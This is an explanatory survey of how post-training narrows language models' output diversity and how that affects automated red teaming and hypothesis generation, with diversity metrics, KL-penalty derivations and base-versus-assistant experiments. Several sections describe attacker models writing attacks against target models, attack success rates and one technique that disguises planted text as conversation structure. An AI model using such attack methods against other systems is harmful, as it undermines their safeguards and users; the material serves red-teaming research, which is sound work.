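# Reduced output diversity in aligned models and its effect on automated red teaming and hypothesis generation

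## Attack sets, test cases and research ideas as samples from a model

Output diversity is how much a language model's replies differ when it is given the same request many times. It matters little to someone who wants a recipe or a bug fix, but a good deal to people who use models to write attacks on other models, write test questions or propose research ideas, because they need many different outputs. Training a language model to be a helpful, careful assistant tends to reduce this diversity. Researchers still disagree about how much of the reduction that training causes and what to do about it.

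The raw model is a *base model*, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for it in a family of openly documented models. Because a base model continues documents, it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. To get a particular kind of output, a user has to write the beginning of a document in which that output would come next. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, generated questions to put to a chatbot by giving a base model the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and letting it continue.

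*Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers, so that it answers instructions instead of continuing them. In preference optimisation, people or other models mark which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to people's rankings, then trains the assistant to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation trains on the preferred and rejected answers themselves and needs no reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Many recent pipelines add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program supplies the reward, for instance by running a unit test on the model's code. An *aligned model* is one that post-training has made helpful and disposed to refuse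 harmful requests.

A language model gives each possible next token a score z. To generate text, software converts these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. A *temperature* T of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

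### Sampling and checking

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does, and automated red teaming uses a model to write the attacks. Each round starts from a goal, such as getting a chatbot to insult its user. An *attacker* model writes a message that might achieve the goal, the *target* model replies, and a *judge* determines whether the target failed. The judge can be another model, a trained classifier or a few lines of code. Some systems pass the target's reply back to the attacker for the next round. Perez and colleagues used this method to test a chatbot with 280 billion parameters on half a million generated questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

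That 3.7% is an *attack success rate* (ASR), here the share of attacks that succeed. Many researchers instead report ASR@k, the share of goals for which at least one of the first k attacks works. The choice of k can change this figure considerably. In one run from *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an attacker without any special training broke the target on 4% of 26 goals at the first attempt and on 15% within eight attempts.

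The same loop can write test cases without any hostile intent. Someone who suspects that a model gives worse medical advice in Spanish can ask another model for five hundred patient questions, throw out the malformed ones and run the rest. Someone looking for research ideas can ask for two hundred hypotheses and have reviewers or experiments sift them. In each case, a model supplies candidates and something else checks them. A classifier can score an attack almost at once, but testing a hypothesis may take months of laboratory work. A search for hypotheses can therefore test only a few candidates, and each repeat takes the place of a new idea.

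A chat answer can be useful without differing from other answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree, eight times each, and 95% of the answers were *oak*. That is a good answer for a user who wants one tree, but the several hundred replies together are nearly useless as a list of trees.

Low diversity in an attack set does more than waste effort, because a target is only as robust as its resistance to the most effective technique. A technique here is a way of constructing an attack, as distinct from its wording. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) expresses the consequence as an inequality. Let R be the target's survival rate against a given class of techniques. If a tester tries only some classes, the lowest R among them can never be lower than the lowest R across all classes. Leaving techniques out can therefore only make the target look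 safer than it is. Low success rates do little harm to a search. Perez and colleagues accepted that most of their test cases would expose nothing, provided that a few among thousands or millions did.

### Measures of diversity and coverage

Five measures of output diversity recur in the research. Some are sensitive to wording, some to meaning and some to technique, so no single number fully describes how varied a set of outputs is.

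Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, introduced *Self-BLEU*. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation for how far a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU treats each of the n texts in a set as the one under test and all the others as its references, then averages:

Self-BLEU = (1/n) · Σ BLEU(textᵢ, all other texts)

A high value means little diversity. For example, suppose the score uses only pairs of neighbouring words and the set is "write a poem about rain", "write a poem about snow" and "list three rivers in Peru". Each poem request shares three of its four pairs with the other, and the rivers request shares none, so the score is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

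*Mean pairwise embedding distance* aims at meaning. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each text into a vector v, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and lower the further apart they point. The measure averages the shortfall from 1 over all pairs:

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over pairs with i < j

Three texts with pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 have distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so D = 0.4. Some researchers instead report the average cosine, 1 − D, which falls as diversity rises. Because raw values depend on the encoder, Tava also divides an attacker's distance after training by its distance before training and calls the ratio Attack Diversity Retention. A ratio of 0.75 means that the attacker has lost a quarter of its original spread.

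An average can hide a clump of copies in an otherwise varied set, which is what the *near-duplicate share* picks up:

near-duplicate share = (number of texts with a near twin in the set) / n

The analyst has to decide how similar two attacks must be to count as near-duplicates; Tava sets the threshold at a cosine similarity above 0.95. If two attacks out of ten differ by a single word and the other eight resemble nothing else in the set, the share of attacks with a near-duplicate is 0.2.

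*Normalised entropy* needs labels. An analyst, or more often a model, assigns each output to one of K categories, and pₖ is the proportion that falls into category k:

H = −(Σ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln K

H is 0 when every output has the same label and 1 when the outputs are spread evenly over all K labels. Tava sorts successful attacks into seven families plus "Other", so K = 8. Before training, the attacker had 20 successes: 13 asked for the forbidden content in another format, 6 tried to override earlier instructions and 1 disguised the request. That gives H = 0.38, which is low, though 20 successes is a very small sample.

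*Coverage* asks only whether a set reaches each item on a fixed list:

coverage = (listed items with at least one success) / (all listed items)

Damianakis and Psounis use a list of six classes of attack on AI agents, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Suppose one attacker succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, always with the same class, and another succeeds in 30 of 100, spread over five classes. The first has a higher success rate, but its coverage is only 1/6 of the classes, compared with 5/6 for the second. For test questions or hypotheses, the list can consist of topics, with each valid output counted as a success. All of these measures have weaknesses, and surface edits can inflate those based on wording or embeddings.

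### How researchers noticed the loss of variety

The term *mode collapse* comes from work on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained against a second network, itself trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. Zhu and colleagues describe how these generators often produced only one sample or a small family of very similar ones. For language models, the term now means that outputs concentrate on a few typical answers when many would be valid.

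The term "mode collapse" caught on for language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022), a forum post published in November 2022 by a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions. Asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model gave nearly the same noncommittal reply every time at temperature 1, often with more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. Raising the temperature did not help. At 1.4 the replies changed little, and at 1.9 they became incoherent without first becoming varied. Janus also altered replies partway through and let the model continue, and most of them drifted back to almost the same ending.

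The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. Eleven days later, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) corrected this, stating that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to documentation that OpenAI released soon afterwards, and that readers reported under the correction, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Earlier tuned models had written many of those outputs, so RLHF may still have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no collapse onto 97.

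Commenters were unconvinced, with some reason. One had found the newer model's poems more alike than its predecessor's, and pointed out that a model can vary a lot at each token and still reach the same outcome, as when a model that OpenAI had accidentally over-trained for positive sentiment ended all its stories at wedding parties. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) later measured variety at the next token separately from variety across whole outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. After the correction, the behaviour of text-davinci-002 is still as strange, but it is no longer direct evidence about RLHF.

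### Where narrowness can come from

The mix-up over text-davinci-002 shows how easily people attribute a narrow set of outputs to the wrong stage of training. At least three stages could be responsible. One is pretraining, because some phrases and ideas recur in written text, and a model that predicts text well will pick them up. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) put "Sure! Happy to help." before a request for metaphors about time, and a base model compared time to a river in 87% of cases. They argue that post-training reveals and amplifies such preferences rather than creating them.

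Post-training is still the usual suspected cause of reduced output diversity. Parikh tested open models at successive stages of post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning moved them furthest towards the answers that nearly all models give. Fortier and colleagues dispute whether fine-tuning creates a preference for those answers or uncovers an existing one.

A red-teaming group can also give a finished assistant training specific to attackers, rewarding it for every successful attack. The attacker may then settle on one method that works, as Perez and colleagues saw in 2022.

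All three sources can affect the same attacker, but an experiment usually isolates one. The "untrained" attacker in Tava's study, whose diversity is set at 100%, is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. The baseline therefore includes any effect of pretraining and post-training on diversity, and the ratio measures only later changes. The source also matters when choosing a remedy. Sampling from a base model may avoid the effects of post-training, but it cannot remove a preference the base model already has or fix a reward that keeps reinforcing the same trick.

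Refusal is a fourth cause, since an aligned model may decline to write an attack. In preliminary tests reported in *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Even a model that Owiredu-Ashley had fine-tuned to stop refusing declined three times in 15 conversations. All three refusals came when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the target, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than the other targets and looked more resistant as a result. An attacker model can write varied attacks on the topics it accepts and still leave out the topics it refuses. If it refuses all requests that involve malware, the results will show no successful malware attacks, and a reader who sees only the success counts will assume the target is safe from them even though none were tested.

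## Why training on reward narrows output, and what a narrow sample misses

If a developer trains an attacker only to maximise its average reward, and one attack earns more than any other, the best possible attacker writes that attack every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that neither wider exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this, because moving probability to the best output always raises the average. Developers therefore usually subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, typically a copy of the model from before this round of training. How much variety survives depends on the size of the penalty and on what the reward measures.

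### The optimum with a penalty

Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of producing output y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. RLHF uses this objective to train assistants, but it can also be used to train attackers. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) write the reward for Perez and colleagues' attacker as a score for how unsafe the target's reply is, minus the same kind of penalty.

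The probabilities must sum to 1. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds that constraint with a multiplier λ, differentiates with respect to each π(y) and sets the result to zero:

R(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every output, solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β).

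Take an attacker with three families of attack, A, B and C. They start with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and succeed 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and the reward is the success rate. At β = 0.05 the multipliers are e⁸, e¹⁰ and e¹², or roughly 2,981, 22,026 and 162,755. Multiplying each by its starting share and rescaling gives new shares of about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. Other values of β give very different mixtures:

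| | Reference model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A (40% success) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.04 | almost 0 |
| Share of B (50% success) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Share of C (60% success) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.9999 |
| Overall success rate | 47% | 50% | 58% | 60% |

At β = 0.05, the attacker's success rate has risen by 11 percentage points, while its normalised entropy over the three families has fallen from 0.94 to 0.54. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the success rate by only two more points, and almost all the attacker's output then comes from family C.

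Dividing one output's probability by another's removes Z and makes the mechanism easier to see. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write it as

ln[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = ln[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

A fixed gap in reward therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which is very large when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used β. At that setting, if two outputs start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times more probable than the other.

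Training on reward does not always narrow output. At β = 0.2, the example attacker spreads its attempts more evenly across families than it did before training, because its rarest family was also its best. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that outputs can be more varied than the distribution they are supposed to match, depending on the model and dataset. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that the penalty prevents collapse altogether, since every option with some probability in the reference model keeps some in the optimum. Those options do keep some probability, but it can be tiny, as with family A's share of about five in a billion at β = 0.01.

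The example also assumes that every attack in a family has the same chance of success, say because the target's replies vary from one try to the next. Suppose instead that 40% of the attacks in A always work and the rest never do, with a reward of 1 or 0, and that B and C are split the same way at their own success rates. The families' average success rates are unchanged, but the optimum is quite different. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β falls, the optimum approaches the reference model with the failures filtered out. Successful attacks keep their old proportions to one another, so the families' shares become 0.426, 0.319 and 0.255, slightly more even than at the start, and nearly every attack works.

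A red team would want that result, but a real network may be unable to represent it. Dymetman gives a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate model stays close to the ideal mixture and gives a valid output 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and gives a valid output 98% of the time. Once β drops below about 0.06, the second model scores higher on the objective. When the ideal mixture is out of reach, a low β therefore favours a less varied model with fewer invalid outputs.

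Even without this problem, graded scores bring back the exponential preference for higher-scoring outputs. Zhao and colleagues argue that a red team has little reason to prefer an attack scored 0.96 for toxicity to one scored 0.83. But at β = 0.05, the optimal policy would be more than 13 times as likely to produce the first as the second if the reference model gave them equal probability.

### Families the attacker has not tried

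The formula covers all possible outputs, but a training run computes rewards only for the attacks the attacker writes. If the example included a family D with a starting share of one in 10,000 and a success rate of 90%, the exact optimum at β = 0.05 would give D about 14% of all attacks. But in a run of 1,000 attacks from the starting model, D has less than a 10% chance of appearing even once. Until it appears, its high success rate has no effect on training, and a reward for success alone gives the attacker no incentive to try new kinds of attack. If D's starting share were exactly zero, its share would be zero even at the optimum.

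Turning up once is not enough either. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the shares move during idealised training on average reward. If pᵢ is the current share of outcome i and aᵢ is its *advantage*, meaning its reward minus the current average, then

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each outcome's push is its advantage multiplied by its current share. At the start of the example, C has an advantage of 0.13 and a share of 0.2, so its push is 0.026. D's advantage is more than three times as large, at 0.43, but its push is 0.000043, about 600 times smaller than C's.

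Sinha and colleagues' equation does not quite support their conclusion that collapse is unavoidable even among equally good outcomes. Once only equally rewarded outcomes remain, every advantage is zero and the shares stop changing. Random variation in what the model samples can still push a real run toward one outcome, as happened in one of their experiments. On a grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, despite a bonus for randomness. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome had appeared recovered all four. The formulas therefore imply that strong training for success will probably reduce attack variety, but the size of the loss has to be measured in experiments.

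### Raters who prefer typical text

An assistant's reward usually comes from people's judgements of its answers, and people may like an answer partly because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They use a base model's probability for a text as a measure of how typical it is and split the reward in two:

R(y) = usefulness(y) + α ln π₀(y)

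Here α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum yields

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(usefulness(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, which sharpens the distribution much as a lower temperature does. If three equally useful answers start with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Here the most common answer gains share, whereas rewarding success moved the attacker towards its rarest family. An assistant trained this way may therefore give a narrow range of answers before anyone trains it to attack.

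To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues selected 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset that has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it.

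They also checked four other preference datasets, where base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These datasets are weaker evidence than HelpSteer. Most had no separate correctness ratings, so the preferred answers may have been more probable because they were better, and GPT-4 did the rating in one of them. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. The fitted α of 0.57 cannot be put directly into the formula's exponent to predict how much output will narrow, because the fit used average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

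Raters' taste also does not easily explain losses that occur before anyone rates anything. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 through its stages of training. The version trained to reason step by step lost 62% of the base model's embedding diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation removed only another 4%. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy example answers without comparing them. The examples may be typical, which could also narrow output, but through a different mechanism from the one in the equation.

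Many developers now use models as raters, which could create a loop where narrowed models reward still narrower writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this effect in two families of models with 7 billion parameters. They asked the model from each training stage which of two stories was better and compared its choices with how predictable the stories were. No trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point higher than its base version's. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out a rise of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. Training had made these models write more predictably without greatly increasing their preference for predictable writing.

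*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the bias would be especially harmful for research ideas. Scientific raters have probably read much of the same literature as the model, so their ratings push it further towards what the field already believes. The argument is plausible, but it is based on incentives, not on measurements of hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt, verbalized sampling, as a remedy for the bias.

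### How many failure families a sample reaches

How much a narrow distribution costs depends on how many draws a tester can afford. Let pᵢ be the probability that one attack exposes failure family i. A single attack misses that family with probability 1 − pᵢ, and n independent attacks all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of distinct families found is therefore

E = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

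*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same reasoning to fuzzing, the automatic generation of test inputs for software. It treats program behaviours as species and test inputs as the animals an ecologist happens to catch.

Suppose a model's failures fall into ten families, and each of an attacker's 20 attacks exposes a failure in one family. If each attack is equally likely to hit any family, the attacker finds 10 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 8.8 families on average. If each attack instead has a 79% chance of hitting one particular family and a 2.3% chance of hitting each of the other nine, the attacker finds about 4.4 on average and would need about 85 attacks to find 8.8.

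When attacks are easy to check, a tester can run those extra attacks. Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions, enough to give even a family that makes up one in 100,000 questions a 99% chance of appearing. A laboratory that can only afford to test 20 hypotheses can't make up for a narrow sample by testing more.

Success rates can point in the opposite direction. Let attacks from the favoured family work 90% of the time and attacks from the other nine 30% of the time. Each pᵢ is now a family's share multiplied by its success rate, and 20 attacks give:

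| | Share in favoured family | Overall success rate | Expected families with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even attacker | 10% | 36% | 5.0 |
| Narrow attacker | 79% | 77% | 2.2 |

The narrow attacker succeeds more than twice as often but finds fewer than half as many families. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar tradeoff in practice from ASPIRE, another red-teaming system, which compared a search that only refined attacks with one that only explored. The refining search succeeded more often (45.5% against 40.0%) but found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploring search found 81.

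Spreading attacks evenly across families helps only if the attacks succeed often enough. If the even attacker succeeded only 5% of the time in every family, its 20 attacks would succeed in fewer than one family on average, and the narrow attacker would be the better choice.

Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of all outputs and of correct outputs separately, on tasks with checkable answers. On a test of precise instruction-following, 83% of the lost diversity was still missing when they counted only correct answers. On a set of programming problems the figure was 38%, and the rest of the loss came from removing different kinds of mistakes.

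### The weakest class of attack

Finding many families matters most when the purpose of a test is to say how safe the target is. In symbols, Damianakis and Psounis's inequality for untested classes is

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

where R_c is the target's survival rate against the best attacker restricted to class c, S is the set of classes tested and C is the full set. In the three-family example, the target survives 60% of attacks from A, 50% from B and 40% from C. Taking those figures as the best that each family can do, the tester reports a worst case of 40%. If family D exists, the true worst case is 10%.

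Concentrating on C does not distort this estimate, because C is the weakest of the three classes the attacker knows. It does harm when the attacker settles on C before D has appeared, or when someone assumes that a target repaired against C is safe. A broad search can also leave a class only partly explored. In a case that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts each. It withstood an attacker confined to one technique, which disguises planted text as part of the conversation's structure, in 36%.

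### When nobody has a list of families

The coverage formula and the inequality both require a complete list of families, which testers rarely have. Böhme partly addresses this with the Good–Turing estimator, borrowed from ecology. It estimates the probability that the next draw will reveal a new species as the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. Twelve hours into a test of an image-processing library, 447 program paths had appeared exactly once among 63.6 million inputs, so the estimated probability that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. A red team could apply the same estimator to its attacks. If six techniques have each appeared exactly once in 200 attacks, the next attack has roughly a 3% chance of using a new one.

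Such an estimate covers only what the generator can produce. An attacker model that refuses to write about malware, or that training has limited to one technique, will soon stop producing techniques that appear only once. The estimate then drops towards zero, which a tester may mistake for a sign that the search is complete.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and Böhme's model requires the probabilities to stay fixed throughout a test. Many attackers break both conditions by using the target's earlier replies. The fuzzer in Böhme's study adapted to what it had found, and most of the forecasts were still close. In the one large miss, the extrapolation made ten minutes into a run predicted that the tests would reach 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but they reached 83.3%. An attacker that keeps reworking its earlier successes will usually find fewer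 families than the formula predicts from its starting shares, while one that successfully avoids repeating itself will find more.

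## Experiments comparing models before and after post-training

The simplest way to test how post-training affects output diversity is to give the same task to a base model and to the assistants built from it. The models share their pretraining, so any difference between their outputs must come from the later training or from the prompts. Prompts are a recurring problem in this research because researchers usually have to word a request differently for a base model.

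### Early comparisons

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first controlled experiments. Kirk's group trained models with 7 billion parameters to summarise texts, and reinforcement learning made the summaries more alike in both wording and meaning, according to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025). Karouzos and colleagues add that diversity fell both among several summaries of one text and across summaries of different texts. Kirk's group compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not show how much of the base model's diversity supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

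In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) approached the question from psychology, where some researchers hope to replace human subjects with models. They had each of ten models simulate 150 people and name, twice, the colour each person associated with each of 199 words. Their score measures how much the disagreement between people differs from the disagreement between one person's two answers. Real people scored 15.82, and no model reached that. Models trained on preferences scored about 0.5 lower on average than their counterparts without that training, a small difference compared with the gap between models and people. The Gemma family was an exception when the researchers varied the temperature.

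This study is also mostly about preference training. Only one of the ten models, Llama 2, was strictly a base model, and Murthy and colleagues dropped it because too many of its answers were invalid.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 model with four assistants built on it: Meta's own, and three successive stages of Tülu 3, an openly published post-training recipe. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base model spread its answers fairly evenly. The assistants were at least roughly ten times further from an even spread, and Meta's assistant answered 7 most of the time. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, so post-training may have strengthened an existing tendency.

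They then had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. The opponent saw the probability of each possible move and chose the best reply to the most likely one. In hide and seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places, so a perfectly random player would escape six times out of seven. The scores below are for the 70-billion-parameter versions and show the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

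| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after preference optimisation | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 45 points in hide and seek but by only 6 in rock paper scissors, where preference optimisation lowered it more. Reinforcement learning changed little in either game. So even with one base model and one training recipe, the stage that causes the largest drop depends on the task.

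In the same study, however, three of the four larger assistants produced a more even spread than the base model when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in a single reply. Among the models with 8 billion parameters, the base model was still the most even by a wide margin. The assistants achieved the more even spread by avoiding repeats. A truly random list of ten such numbers usually contains about three repeats, while the assistants' lists usually contained none. Avoiding repeats is a fault in a random number generator, but it is useful to someone who wants ten different test questions.

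West and Potts also ran a poetry contest with four topics and five poems per model on each. Human judges picked a base-model poem as the most original on all four topics, but never as the most pleasant. Across the poems, judges' overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This fits the typicality-bias account, though twelve contests of fifteen poems are weak evidence for such a general claim.

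### Where in post-training the loss occurs

Fortier and colleagues used more natural requests. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for three instrumental pieces suited to a rainy night, from successive stages of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The table gives the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt. Higher values mean less variety.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
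|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Most of the prompts were already above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers have converged before preference training begins, and that the later stages add only modestly to this convergence. The prompts that gave the most uniform answers were nearly the same from one stage to the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

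The conclusion is fair for Olmo 3 but too strong for Tülu 3. Measured by embedding distance, preference optimisation removed about a third of the remaining diversity in both Tülu models, compared with about a seventh in the Olmo models. Reinforcement learning had very little effect on any of the four models.

A larger gap is that the comparison includes no base model. Fortier and colleagues left it out because the special prompt a base model needs could itself change how varied the answers are. Without that baseline, a similarity of 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning is compatible with a large loss of diversity at that stage or with almost none. Fifty answers about music for a rainy night would score well above zero even if no two recommended the same piece, because they share a subject. The prompts also come from a collection that earlier researchers had found to produce similar answers.

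Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of the smaller Olmo 3, including the base model, on 15 kinds of task, with 16 answers per prompt. Two of the versions, a step-by-step reasoning model and an ordinary assistant, went through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with different data. The reasoning model ended with 38% of the base model's embedding diversity. Almost all of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which used examples written by just two other models. The assistant was trained on examples from a broader set of sources. Its diversity was 38% below the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, then fell another 23 points with preference optimisation and 5 with reinforcement learning, leaving it at 34% of the base model's level.

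The ordinary assistant's supervised training started from the reasoning version, after that version's output diversity had already collapsed. The broader data in this training restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Turning off the written reasoning restored none of it on almost every task.

A third line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation. These versions kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much, at least in this amount and with these rewards. But they were far less capable than the two full assistants. They solved between 50% and 61% of the problems on a school mathematics test, while the full assistants solved 93% and 80%.

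These numbers probably understate the base model's lead in raw variety, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled everything at a temperature of 0.6, while the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The choice of measure matters even more. On story prompts, the reasoning model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only wording would have led to the conclusion that post-training made the stories more diverse.

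### Whether post-training creates preferences or uncovers them

A drop in output diversity after supervised fine-tuning does not show that the model learned its most frequent answers from the fine-tuning data. Fortier and colleagues attribute those answers to pretraining, and they tested this view by controlling exactly what data one model was trained on.

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 general instructions with answers, plus 30 example metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 dealt with the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they expected to see. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic from the fine-tuned model. Four of the five topics still had a clear most common image, such as a river for time. Since the examples had taught only the form, they infer that the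 base model already tended to produce these images.

Next they added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data, in separate runs:

- When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of outputs, depending on the topic.
- When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%.
- When it used a food that the model had never mentioned, such as a sandwich for time, the model did not pick it up at all.

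They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

Their own follow-up experiment contradicts the last part of that claim. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data, the model adopted it after five to seven copies, which is still less than 1% of the training set. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a generous test, because assistants converge on answers to many requests that never occur in their fine-tuning data. That reply is good for rare requests but weaker for common ones, since a dataset of two million answers written by two models could easily contain the same stock image many times.

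Their other evidence comes from prompting base models directly. When the prompt opened the way a cheerful assistant would, Llama 3.1 used a river in 87% of its time metaphors, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. So a model without post-training can be as repetitive as an assistant, which is evidence against blaming post-training alone.

However, the repetition was easy to reduce by changing the prompt. Given only the words "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 produced metaphors about rubber bands and worms. Fortier and colleagues also gave it three sample metaphors first. After three well-known ones, 82% of the model's own metaphors used rivers and 17% used thieves. After three less conventional ones, rivers fell to 27% and thieves to 2%, and the rest were spread over 26 other images. Some topics never converged much. The most common image for nostalgia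 accounted for between 16% and 31% of outputs, even with the assistant's opening. A base model seems to have several sets of preferences, and the prompt determines which one appears in its outputs. Fine-tuning would then select one of these sets, rather than only reveal a single existing preference. Fortier and colleagues report that the most common image often differed between the base model, their fine-tuned version and Meta's assistant.

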